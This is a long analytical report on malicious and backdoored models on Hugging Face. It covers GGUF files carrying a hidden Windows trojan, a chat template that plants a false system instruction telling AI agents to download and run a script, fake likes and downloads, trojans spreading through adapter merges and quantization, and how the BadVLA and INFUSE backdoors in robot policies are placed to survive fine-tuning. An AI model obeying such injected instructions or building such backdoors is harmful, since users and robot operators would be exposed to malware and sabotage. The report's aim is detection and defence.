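Attackers use model hubs to spread malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and finding five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads. One person can download a file several times, and nobody knows how many computers the malware infected.

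All five were language models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, which were downloaded 1,488 and 458 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Each file had a Windows remote-access program after the model data, in a part that loading software never reads. At first, nothing in either file would start the program. On 26 November the account changed both templates so that the model began every reply with a command. Loading the model still did no harm, but a user who ran the command would unpack and start the malware.

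Reports disagree about when the files first appeared. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of an article from the Japanese site Gigazine, gives 14 and 16 November. KIberblick and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, give 22 and 24 November. The update therefore came either 10 to 12 days or 2 to 4 days after the upload. Either way, someone who read the template on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong with it.

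A user who had pinned the first revision would have kept the harmless template, but the file already contained the malware.

The other three models came from the account timdedid. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This closely resembles a trojan with a text trigger, except that anyone can open the template and read the rule, which they couldn't do if it were in the weights.

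Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, or about one in 45,000 of the 226,310 GGUF repositories Faisal counts in the scan. Neither figure estimates how common trojaned weights are. Düzgün's detection tool checks for harmful templates and hidden bytes without running the model, so it would miss a trojaned robot policy stored in an ordinary file.

The appended malware would not work in a safetensors file, because the loader would reject it. But safetensors models can also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, and Düzgün notes that the template attack applies to them too. For a robot policy, a late edit to the normalization statistics or the Python code could be just as harmful. A reviewer should therefore recheck every file in an approved repository after an update, even if the weights are the same.

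### How merges and copies pass a trojan on

People often build new models from other people's models, and a trojan can spread this way without anyone intending it. The simplest case is further fine-tuning. If the base matrix W₀ contains a trojan, the trojan is still there after someone adds a new LoRA adapter. The new training may weaken it by chance, but the person doing the training has no reason to try.

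Merging combines several fine-tuned models or adapters into one. In a simple version, the merged matrix is a weighted sum:

W = W₀ + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂

Here ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the two weight updates, and w₁ and w₂ set their strengths. If ΔW₁ contains a trojan, a smaller w₁ weakens the trojan, but nothing in the sum specifically removes it.

In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could exploit this with language-model adapters. They trained an adapter that contained only the hidden behaviour, then merged it with adapters made for useful tasks, without further training. They tested the method on versions of Llama and Mistral, on tasks including commonsense questions, medical questions and programming. The merged adapters kept both the useful skill and the trojan "to a reasonable level".

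An attacker could therefore train one trojan and attach it to many popular adapters. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted 1,909 shared adapters on Hugging Face for Llama-2-7B alone, of which 1,836 were LoRA adapters.

An honest user who merges two downloaded adapters can spread a trojan by the same arithmetic, and may see nothing wrong with either adapter beforehand. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes a trojaned programming adapter that made a language model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. It scored almost the same as the clean adapter on a programming test (0.194 against 0.198), so a user relying on ordinary tests would have no reason to leave it out of a merge. If merging weakened a robot trojan until it worked only half the time, it would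 still be dangerous and would be harder to find, because a tester who happened to try the right trigger once might see nothing unusual.

*LoBAM* reports that a single malicious fine-tune can compromise a merged model even if the attacker has only enough compute for LoRA training. None of these studies tested robot policies, where a trojan may survive merging better or worse. Robot policies often have separate action heads, and a trojan that depends on one head might stop working if the user replaces it, but this is a guess and users shouldn't rely on it.

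A trojan can also arrive in a converted copy of a model. Changing only the file format preserves the weights and any trojan in them. Quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, changes them slightly. This can't be relied on to disable a trojan, and an attacker can exploit the rounding. *Mind the Gap* presents language models that appear benign at full precision but become malicious when converted to GGUF. The attack worked on three models and nine types of GGUF quantization.

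In that situation, an honest volunteer could convert the original checkpoint and publish the harmful version under their own name. Tests of that checkpoint would not have revealed the problem, so a user should test the exact file that will run on the robot.

The lineage check for a merged model has to cover every parent. If the card names two parents with their revisions and describes a third only as "a grasping adapter", the origin of the whole merge is uncertain.

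### What a takedown reaches

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from Düzgün's scan. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article by 黃 in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, reports that the download count had by then risen to 2,807, which would mean 379 more downloads in the two days after the warning. That figure may be unreliable, because the article also describes the first Mir2k files as clean, which the other reports contradict.

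The takedown didn't remove copies of the files elsewhere. KIberblick found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site that distributes language models, where the page showed 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 hash matched that of the Hugging Face file. Copies already downloaded also stayed on people's computers, and some companies may have kept others in model caches and internal registries.

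Hashes can identify exact copies of a file, including renamed ones. They are much less useful against a trojan in the weights, because every fine-tuned, merged or quantized descendant has a different hash. To find those descendants, a hub needs a record of which models derive from which. Hugging Face lists the adapters associated with each base model, so it could warn their owners if the base turned out to be trojaned. But Hugging Face relies on uploaders to declare where their models came from, and some leave the metadata empty.

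Robot operators can't count on a warning from the hub, so for each machine they should record the account, commit and file hashes of its policy, the base model and any merged parents. When a hub withdraws a model, they can then look up which machines are running it or a model derived from it.

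## Whether downloads, likes and account history reveal a bad upload

Downloads, likes and account history reflect how much attention a model gets, but they are much less useful for telling a trojaned upload from an honest one, because an attacker can raise most of these figures and most honest uploads score close to zero. Someone choosing between two copies of OpenVLA will probably still look at them before opening any files.

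### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for certain files, usually over the last 30 days | Automated requests, local copies |
| Likes | Logged-in accounts that have clicked the like button | One person running many accounts |
| Trending rank | Recent attention compared with other repositories | A burst of fake activity |
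| Account age | Time since someone registered the account | Accounts registered early and left idle |
| Organization badge | The type of organization, such as a company or university | Someone registering in another organization's name |
| Derived models | Repositories whose uploaders name this one as their base | Spam uploads, missing or false declarations |

A program can add to a model's download count on Hugging Face without fetching any weights. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every HTTP request for certain "query files", including GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which only ask for details such as its size. The default query file is config.json, but for some libraries the site may look at adapter_config.json instead.

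Suppose a laboratory has ten robot arms, and the software on each requests the policy's configuration file from the hub whenever it starts, five times a day. In 30 days the laboratory adds 10 × 5 × 30 = 1,500 downloads to the policy's count. A company that copies the policy once to its own server and runs it on 500 arms may add only one.

For datasets, Hugging Face counts all files that one IP address requests within five minutes as a single download, to try to avoid counting one person twice (*Datasets Download Stats*). Its page on model downloads has no such rule.

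The count can also be too low. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that fetching a model through a direct link or Hugging Face's Python library didn't raise its count. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml, and the site counted requests for that file. Robot repositories often have unusual layouts, so a policy with no trojan could show no downloads while several laboratories are using it.

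Even a model's all-time download total can fall. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), reports that the totals for three popular language models fell by 3.6% to 10.4% over five days in June 2026. One model lost 1.7 million downloads. Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue and that they were working on it. So a falling total doesn't mean that the hub has caught someone cheating.

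Trending rank seems to depend heavily on recent activity, since a fake OpenAI repository reached first place in under 18 hours. The number of derived models depends on a tag that each derivative's uploader fills in. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open language models, counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but spam still caused most of an unusual jump in June 2024. Even genuine derivatives offer little reassurance, because people who fine-tune a model have no particular reason to check it for trojans first.

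*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected the badges on uploaders' profile pages. About two-thirds of the models it compared came from accounts with no badge for a company, university or other organization, so lacking one is normal. Having a badge doesn't prove who runs the account, since a researcher was able to register an organization in a company's name.

### How closely the counts follow real use

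Ranking models by downloads often gives a different order from ranking them by likes. Wu and colleagues compared the two counts for 66,909 Hugging Face models, using data from 28 February 2026, and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean unrelated ones. The sample left out models with fewer than two likes, so the correlation across the whole site could be higher or lower.

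*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) compared likes and downloads with a rough measure of use, the number of Hugging Face Spaces that used each model. Spaces are web pages where people can try out an application, often a demonstration of a model. In data from October 2023, use in Spaces had a correlation of 0.66 with likes and 0.29 with downloads, so likes may be the better guide to what developers choose to build with. However, the study appears to have used Pearson correlation, which a few extremely popular models can dominate, and one language model alone appeared in about 1,000 Spaces. A robot policy that runs on a laboratory's own computer may also never appear in a Space.

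Lambert and Brand are more positive about downloads. They acknowledge that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the counts, especially for small models, and that a large deployment can count as a single download. They still found that downloads agreed well with their other usage data. Download counts are reasonable for their purpose of comparing families such as Qwen and Llama, which have hundreds of millions of downloads each. The counts are little help in judging a robot adapter with 40 downloads, because one laboratory's test script could account for all of them.

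None of these studies tested whether popular models are safer. A perfect measure of popularity would still leave that question open.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake repository with the copied model card mentioned earlier.

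The important difference between the fake card and OpenAI's was that the fake one told users to run a start file or a Python script. The script produced fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and, on Windows, ran it out of sight. The command led to a program that stole passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository, and even a user who had pinned the commit would have received the new version.

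The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, or more than 225 downloads a minute. HiddenLayer considers both the like and download counts "almost certainly artificially inflated", so nobody can use them to estimate how many people ran the malware.

The names of the accounts that gave the likes are the best evidence that the likes were fake. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the 667 names consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. Some of the accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April containing a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address.

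Two naming patterns covered 98.5% of the accounts that liked the malware in less than a day, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the accounts were genuine. However, a name such as maria-lopez482 doesn't prove that an account is fake, and HiddenLayer gives no comparison with the accounts that liked OpenAI's genuine model.

Anyone who judged the repository by its downloads, likes or trending rank would have trusted it. HiddenLayer identified it by its malicious code, and the account names were supporting evidence.

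### The game-cheat campaign

In late November 2026, attackers flooded Hugging Face and GitHub with pages offering cheats and automation tools for video games such as Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which sent visitors to 1,559 GitHub repositories and from there to a fake download page. That page told visitors to paste a command into Windows or download a password-protected archive. One installer contained a program that steals information from Windows computers, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026).

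The 3,501 Spaces belonged to 175 accounts, about 20 each. Most of these accounts were created the year before, so a rule rejecting accounts less than six months old would have missed them. On GitHub, the attackers created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours, and their accounts gave one another some 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Each repository had about 200 stars, so it looked well used but not famous.

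Account age and star counts did not expose the campaign, but its coordination was conspicuous. All of the Spaces appeared on the same day, and the accounts promoted one another. This would have been hard to see from a single repository, but a hub could compare all 175 accounts. JFrog found signs of at least three waves, and its researchers think the attackers expected each batch to last only a couple of days. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them.

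Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) describes an earlier campaign with similar clues, investigated by Check Point, another security company. At least six GitHub accounts promoted fake trading and gambling tools and sometimes appeared as contributors to one another's repositories. The tools also had more than 44,000 recorded downloads on SourceForge, a software site, but about 37,460 of them (85%) seemed to come from Android devices, which couldn't run the software because it worked only on Windows and macOS. Check Point suggested that a bank of Android devices had inflated the total.

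The attackers in that case also arranged favourable comments on VirusTotal, a site where people check files for malware. A reviewer who distrusted the stars and checked VirusTotal could have found praise arranged by the same attackers.

IBM's *3,000 “ghost accounts” on GitHub spreading malware* reports that a high number of stars made Check Point's researchers suspicious in a 2024 campaign that used thousands of these accounts. The accounts also did ordinary things on the site, which helped them pass as real users. Some activity on an account therefore doesn't prove that a real person is behind it.

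In these campaigns, a number's size mattered less than whether it was consistent with everything else. A similar check may work for robot adapters. An OpenVLA adapter needs the OpenVLA base model, so an adapter with ten times as many monthly downloads as its base deserves a closer look. The difference could have an innocent explanation. For example, users might keep a local copy of the base but request the adapter's configuration every day.

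### When a signal counts as evidence

A signal is evidence of a trojan only if it is more common among trojaned uploads than among clean ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Writing T for a trojaned upload, C for a clean one and S for the signal:

P(T given S) / P(C given S) = [P(T) / P(C)] × [P(S given T) / P(S given C)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds of a trojan before anyone looks at the signal. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among trojaned uploads than among clean ones. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the signal doesn't change the odds.

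Take 10,000 robot uploads and assume that ten contain a trojan, or 0.1%. Assume also that:

- six of the ten trojaned uploads come from accounts less than a year old, compared with 30% of clean ones;
- five of the ten have at least two likes because the attackers bought them, compared with 7% of clean ones;
- four of those five have mostly bot-like likes, compared with 0.1% of clean uploads.

The 7% is based on data from Wu and colleagues. Of the 967,002 models that were old and large enough for their study, 66,909 had at least two likes. The other figures are invented to show the method.

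| Signal | Trojaned uploads with it | Clean uploads with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an upload with the signal is trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account less than a year old | 6 | 2,997 | 2 | 0.2% |
| At least two likes | 5 | 699 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Mostly bot-like likes | 4 | 10 | 400 | 29% |

If an upload comes from a young account, the chance that it contains a trojan rises from 0.1% to only 0.2%. A hub that rejected every upload from a young account would block six trojans and 2,997 clean uploads, and it would still let the other four trojans through.

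In the second row, having likes makes an upload more suspicious because we assumed that half of the attackers buy likes while most honest uploaders get none. If no attacker bought likes and trojaned policies earned them as often as clean ones, likes would not change the chance of a trojan. They would be reassuring only if trojaned uploads received fewer than clean ones. Even if trojaned uploads were half as likely as clean ones to have two likes, finding two likes would lower the chance of a trojan only from 0.1% to 0.05%.

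Likes that appear to come from bots are much more informative because honest uploaders rarely have them. In this example, a reviewer who investigated all 14 uploads with such likes would find four trojans. But the absence of these likes is only weak evidence that an upload is safe, since six of the other 9,986 uploads (0.06%) are also trojaned. An attacker can avoid the check by not buying likes.

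The result also depends on the share of robot uploads that contain a trojan, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100,000, finding bot-like likes on an upload would raise the chance that it is trojaned to about 0.4% instead of 29%. The results of detectors that examine weights depend on the same unknown rate.

A reviewer can also go wrong by counting related signals separately. In the Privacy Filter case, the downloads, the likes and the top trending spot probably all came from the same burst of fake activity. Multiplying three likelihood ratios as if these signals were independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence for or against the upload.

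### Why the malware cases are a limited guide

These campaigns spread malware, and a trojaned robot policy would differ from them in ways that mostly favour the attacker.

A year on the hub without complaints is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe. Ordinary malware gives users reasons to complain soon after they run it, such as stolen passwords or antivirus alerts, but a trojaned checkpoint may never draw complaints. If the trigger is a particular blue cup and none of the first 50 users has one, the robot will behave normally for all 50.

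Malware campaigns also need many victims quickly, before the hub removes the files. They therefore have good reason to inflate downloads and get onto the trending list, which produces the bursts of activity and strange account names that investigators look for. Someone sabotaging robots may need only one warehouse or laboratory to use the policy. They could publish it without promotion, wait months and send the link to the intended victim. The upload would have few downloads and no likes, like many others on the hub.

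A trojaned policy can also earn a good reputation from real users. Robotics researchers might well like a policy as capable as the BadVLA models, recommend it and build on it. Checking that the likes came from real people would then confirm only that the policy works well without its trigger.

The known cases are the ones someone caught, so they probably over-represent careless and conspicuous attackers. HiddenLayer could identify the fake Privacy Filter by its malicious script. If the repository had held a weight trojan instead, investigators who noticed the same fake likes might have found only files that looked harmless. The hub would then have to decide whether to remove a model for its publisher's behaviour alone. Removal seems reasonable when the likes are clearly fake, since faking them is already deceptive, but fake likes wouldn't establish that the weights contain a trojan.

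### Honest small laboratories and planted uploads

There seems to be no published count of the robot policies and adapters on Hugging Face, or of how their downloads are distributed. Searching the site by task or base model would miss repositories without metadata, such as *Franka Pico4 Pi0 Models*, and include any upload with a false tag. Bayes' rule requires comparing bad uploads with normal ones, and without a reliable count it is hard to say what a normal robot upload looks like.

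Studies of the whole site cover robot models poorly. Wu and colleagues excluded repositories smaller than 300 MiB, and a typical OpenVLA adapter is only about 195 MB. They also excluded those less than 180 days old, which leaves out new uploads. When they sorted models by task, too few reinforcement-learning models remained to analyse, and robot policies had no category of their own.

The best available guess is that downloads of robot policies are distributed like those of other models on the hub. In Osborne and colleagues' 2023 data, 71% of 348,181 models had no downloads in the previous 30 days, while the top 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. If robot policies are similar, official releases get nearly all the downloads, and the typical fine-tune from a small laboratory gets none or almost none.

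Other supposed warning signs are also common. Osborne and colleagues found that 91% of models had no likes, 87% had a single contributor, 84% had no discussions and 65% had no licence. A doctoral student's hurried upload could easily have all four traits, and so could an upload from an attacker who made no effort to look credible.

An attacker who makes an effort can produce a better page than the student. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the most downloaded 10% of the models they studied from the bottom 80%. It had an AUC of 0.861, so it would rank a random popular model above a random unpopular one about 86% of the time. Its most useful features included the length of the model card, the size of the model and the number of links to GitHub. Cards for popular models had a median of 451 words, against 234 for unpopular ones, and tended to include more code examples and links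 to papers.

The uploader controls nearly all of those features. An attacker can write a 451-word card and link to the real OpenVLA paper in an afternoon, so a polished page is no evidence against a trojan. Wu and colleagues point out that longer cards don't necessarily cause popularity, but a polished page may help the attacker if users take it as a sign of quality.

The classifier did worst when predicting likes within the university group, with an AUC of 0.765, and many robot policies come from university laboratories. Wu and colleagues suggest that likes for academic models may depend more on how visible the paper is or on its authors' reputation. A good policy from an obscure laboratory could easily have few likes.

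A user probably can't distinguish a small laboratory's honest fine-tune from a carefully planted one using the repository page alone. Contacting the laboratory through its university website can establish whether its members published the files, but the files could still contain a trojan even if they did.

### Signals that are harder to fake

Hugging Face lists the accounts that liked a model, so a reviewer can check whether those accounts have their own robot models, datasets or published work. Ten likes from people who have worked with the same robot arm are better evidence than 600 from empty accounts. But attackers can give fake accounts some ordinary activity, as the ghost accounts on GitHub showed, and even a real person may have liked the model without running the policy.

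A model that gains 600 likes overnight is more suspicious than one that gains them over two years, unless there was a launch or a news story that day. A burst of downloads is weaker evidence. Lambert and Brand had to filter sudden spikes out of the daily download figures for well-known language models, and some of the variation had no obvious explanation. A test system that starts requesting the configuration file every few minutes can cause the same spike as a fraudster.

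Outsiders also have trouble seeing the history, because the site shows current totals and a reviewer has to save them every day to build a record. The dashboard in Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* shows organizations on paid plans their own downloads over time, but not those of other people's models. Hugging Face can look for bursts much more easily because it handles the requests. It could help users by publishing each model's daily downloads, excluding those from obvious bots.

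**Independent reproductions.** If other laboratories run a policy and get the advertised success rate, the uploader's claims about performance are probably true. As with the uploader's own benchmark, this doesn't rule out a trojan. Each additional laboratory does give the trigger another chance to appear by accident. Suppose 2% of laboratories happen to have the trigger object in view. If 20 of them test the policy independently, the chance that at least one has it there is:

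1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

That is a worthwhile chance, but someone must also notice that the failures happened when the object was present. Success rates alone wouldn't show this. Videos and notes about what was on the table would let others look for a pattern later. If the trigger is a rare phrase or a particular starting pose, 20 laboratories might never come across it.

A training log records the dataset, the number of steps and the error at each stage of training. An attacker can copy a log from an honest run or write a false one, so having one proves little. It is still useful because it contains specific details that a reviewer can check. If the log lists 500 demonstrations and the linked dataset contains 430, the uploader should be able to explain the difference. Honest researchers also mislabel files and lose track of dataset versions, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but doesn't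 prove an attack.

Published training data is more useful than a log because a user can inspect it. The inspection has to be thorough, since Bühler and Schutera needed only three poisoned demonstrations to make their robot arm freeze on command. Even if every published demonstration is clean, the uploader may have trained on others and left them out.

Retraining the adapter from the published data and comparing it with the uploader's weights won't reliably reveal a bad upload, because training involves random choices and two honest runs usually produce different weights. But if the base model comes from the official account and the demonstrations are clean, the user can run the retrained adapter instead and never load the uploader's weights on the robot.

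## Where a trojan sits in a robot policy's weights

A reviewer can't tell from the repository page whether an upload contains a trojan, but if they have the exact base model, they can subtract its weights from the upload's to see which parts of the policy changed and by how much. Researchers have built trojans in several parts of robot policies, and each kind should leave a somewhat different pattern of changes. However, there seems to be no published test of whether these patterns distinguish trojaned robot policies from benign fine-tunes.

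### Comparing a copy with its base

Most VLAs have four main modules: a vision encoder, a projector that passes image features to the language model, the language model itself (the language backbone) and an action head. The original OpenVLA has no separate action head.

*Revisiting Parameter Redundancy* and similar work on shrinking these models shows how unevenly the weights are divided. *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts 982 weight tensors (blocks of numbers, such as matrices) in OpenVLA, with 685 in the vision encoders, 291 in the language model and only six in the projector. π0.5 has 812, including 437 in the vision encoder, 164 in the language model, 201 in the action expert and two in the projector. An average over the whole checkpoint could easily hide a change to the projector, so it makes sense to examine each module separately:

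1. Download the exact revision of the base model. If the copy is an adapter, add it to the base so that both models have full-size matrices.
2. Match the tensors by name and shape, and list any that only one model has.
3. Subtract the base weights from the copy's weights and summarize the differences for each module.
4. Run both models on the same images and instructions, and compare the output of each module.
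5. Compare the results with those for honest fine-tunes of the same base.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, define measures that suit the third and fourth steps. They used them to choose a place for a trojan, but a defender can calculate the same numbers. The mean absolute parameter difference of a module is

D = (1/N) × Σ |θ_copy − θ_base|

where N is the number of weights in the module and the sum runs over all of them.

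Suppose a module has a million weights. D is 0.0001 if every weight moves by 0.0001, and also if 100 weights move by 1 and the rest stay exactly the same. The first change looks like ordinary training, while the second looks as if someone edited a few weights directly. Because D is the same in both cases, a reviewer should also check the largest single change and the number of weights that haven't changed at all.

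Zhou and colleagues also calculate a weighted version, which multiplies each change by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the model's error on sample data. This helps separate important changes from harmless ones. But if the samples don't include the trigger, a weight that matters only when the trigger is in view may look unimportant.

Activation shift compares what a module does rather than the numbers stored in it:

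A = 1 − CKA(H_base, H_copy)

H_base and H_copy are the module's outputs, or activations, for the same set of inputs. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. If the patterns of similarity match perfectly, CKA is 1 and the activation shift is 0.

This measure can miss a trojan if none of the test images contains the trigger. A reviewer might run 500 ordinary images through both models and find almost no shift, because the copy behaves differently only when a red mug is on the table. CKA also ignores some real changes, such as doubling all of a module's activations.

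The activation shift can also point to the wrong module. A change in the vision encoder alters the input to everything after it, so an untouched language model may show a large shift. Activation shift and weight difference are most useful together, because the weight difference shows which module someone changed and the activation shift shows whether the change had an effect on the images tested.

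### BadVLA and the altered projector

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a trojan in the policy's perception module. The attacker first alters that module so that ordinary images produce roughly the same features as before, while images with the trigger produce very different ones. The attacker then freezes the module and trains the rest of the policy on clean demonstrations. Because the rest of the policy is never trained on the triggered features, its actions are unpredictable when the trigger appears, so the trojan causes general failure instead of one particular movement.

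The altered perception module was the projector in OpenVLA, and the projector and vision encoder in SpatialVLA. The cosine similarity between the features of images with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 before the attack to 0.21 afterwards. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of features point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

They also tested leaving out parts of the training. Without the part that pushes triggered features away from ordinary ones, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, while the policy still completed 92.1% of its tasks without the trigger. This is good evidence that separating the features causes the failures.

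When the later training on clean demonstrations was skipped, the policy with the altered projector completed no tasks, even without the trigger. The altered projector seems to have changed the features of clean images enough to break the rest of the policy, although the training that altered it was meant to keep those features the same. A comparison on clean images might therefore show an activation shift at the projector.

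The weight comparison would be harder to interpret. It should show a changed projector, but the later training also changes the rest of the policy, as an honest fine-tune would. The projector's update might have a different rank from the language model's because the attacker trained them separately. An ordinary LoRA recipe often uses the same rank throughout, but an honest developer could have good reasons to use different ranks. The clearest sign is the gap between features with and without the trigger, which a reviewer can see only by testing the right trigger. *BadVLA* tests image compression and added noise as defences, but reports no test of weight comparison as a detector.

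BadVLA also works poorly with some triggers. An and colleagues adapted it to π0 and found that a white block of pixels caused failure in 95% to 100% of trials. With less conspicuous triggers, such as an upside-down cup, the failure rate was only 11% to 15% on the Goal and Spatial suites. They suggest that vision models learn similar features for upright and upside-down cups, which makes those features hard to force apart. The results come from researchers presenting a rival attack, but the explanation is plausible.

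### Calculating BadVLA's attack success rate

The formula in *BadVLA* differs from the simple one given earlier because it includes the results of an untampered policy:

ASR = min(1, (1 − S_trigger / B_trigger) × (S_clean / B_clean))

S is the trojaned policy's success rate and B is the baseline, the untampered policy's success rate. The subscripts say whether the trigger is present. On LIBERO-10, with a block of pixels as the trigger, the trojaned policy completed 95.0% of its tasks without the trigger and none with it. The baseline was 96.7% in both conditions, so:

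(1 − 0 / 96.7) × (95.0 / 96.7) = 1 × 0.982 = 98.2%

The robot failed every trial with the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is below 100% only because the trojaned policy did slightly worse than the baseline in trials without the trigger.

Because the formula includes the baseline, it excludes failures that the mug causes without a trojan. In the Object suite, a red mug lowered the untampered policy's success from 98.3% to 95.0%. The formula still counts any other task failure as a success for the attacker.

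Elsewhere, the paper reports the same LIBERO-10 result as an ASR of 100%, because its table of training components gives the baseline as 95.0% instead of 96.7%. Nearly all the published success rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 trials per setting. If so, the two baselines differ by one trial. Even with no successes in 60 triggered trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 5%.

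The average attack success rate over the four suites was 98.3% with the block of pixels as the trigger, 97.8% with a red mug and 96.1% with a red stick. In three simulated tasks with SpatialVLA, the trigger reduced task success from 70% to zero.

*BadVLA* compares these results with two simpler attacks, but both produced policies that completed no tasks even without the trigger, so their attack success rate was zero. This is a poor comparison, because poisoned demonstrations barely reduced OpenVLA's clean success in the DropVLA tests. BadVLA works in simulation, but the comparison doesn't show that it works better than a well-implemented simpler attack.

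### INFUSE and the modules that fine-tuning barely changes

Many users fine-tune a downloaded policy on their own demonstrations before running it. Zhou and colleagues designed the INFUSE attack to survive this fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on clean data from the four LIBERO suites and a real robot, then measured how much each module changed. The vision encoder, projector and language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the small network that feeds in the robot's joint readings. INFUSE places the trojan in the modules that changed little and leaves the others frozen.

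Those modules contain nearly all of the policy's weights, so this doesn't narrow the location much. The ratio also compares average updates per weight. If a backbone had 7 billion weights and an action head had 100 million, an average update 100 times smaller in the backbone would still add up to 70% of the action head's total change.

The results after users' clean fine-tuning, calculated with BadVLA's formula, were as follows:

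| Policy and test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv (another simulator) | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Average of the three simulated tests | 91.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 91.0% and 38.8%, while its main text emphasizes 95.3% and 31.7%. The figures differ because the abstract's are averages across all three simulated tests, while the 95.3% for INFUSE is for OpenVLA on LIBERO alone.

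The result on the real arm is weaker than 79.8% suggests, because the INFUSE policy failed most of its tasks even without the trigger. It completed 28.3% of them without the trigger and 5.3% with it. An operator would have trouble noticing the difference, and a policy this unreliable is unlikely to be put to serious use.

Zhou and colleagues also tried other locations for the trojan. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, the ASR was 42.2% for a trojan spread over the whole model and 10.8% for one placed only in the modules that change most. Location seems to affect whether this kind of trojan survives.

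Ordinary fine-tuning changes the action head most, but INFUSE freezes it and changes the vision encoder, projector and language backbone. A newly trojaned copy could therefore stand out, because those three parts would differ from the base model while the action head was identical. A reviewer could see this only if the base model had a separate action head and nobody had trained the copy further.

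Nobody appears to have tested this pattern as a detector. Zhou and colleagues tested "ΔW auditing", which resets some of the modules to try to remove a trojan, not to detect one. Resetting 20% of the modules lowered the attack success rate from 95.3% to 90.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for unusually static modules as future work.

### Conflicting results on whether BadVLA survives fine-tuning

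*BadVLA* reports that its trojan survives clean fine-tuning. The researchers implanted the trojan in a policy for one LIBERO suite and then fine-tuned it on another. Across the 12 combinations, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged about 93%. Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7% on LIBERO.

The two tests may have let the user change different modules. Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. The BadVLA researchers froze the projector when they first built the trojan, but their description of the test doesn't specify whether they also froze it when they fine-tuned for the new suite. If they did, that fine-tuning couldn't have altered the part that recognizes the trigger.

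Location alone doesn't explain why BadVLA failed to survive Zhou and colleagues' test. BadVLA puts its trojan in OpenVLA's projector, which they list among the modules that fine-tuning barely changes. Perhaps a small change to the projector is enough to disable the trojan, or perhaps the rest of the policy learns to compensate for the triggered features. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

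Both figures also come from interested parties, one from BadVLA's developers and the other from competitors, and there seems to be no independent measurement. An and colleagues report a result between those two figures for their own attack, whose ASR fell from 100% to 67.7% on the Goal suite and from 73.3% to 55.6% on Spatial after 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning. A user who has fine-tuned a suspect copy shouldn't assume the trojan is gone.

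### FlowHijack and the start of the velocity field

FlowHijack changes how π0 begins to turn random noise into an action. π0 does this in ten steps. At each step, the network calculates a direction and speed, and these velocities make up the velocity field. An and colleagues trained the policy to give wrong velocities near the start when the trigger is present and normal ones otherwise.

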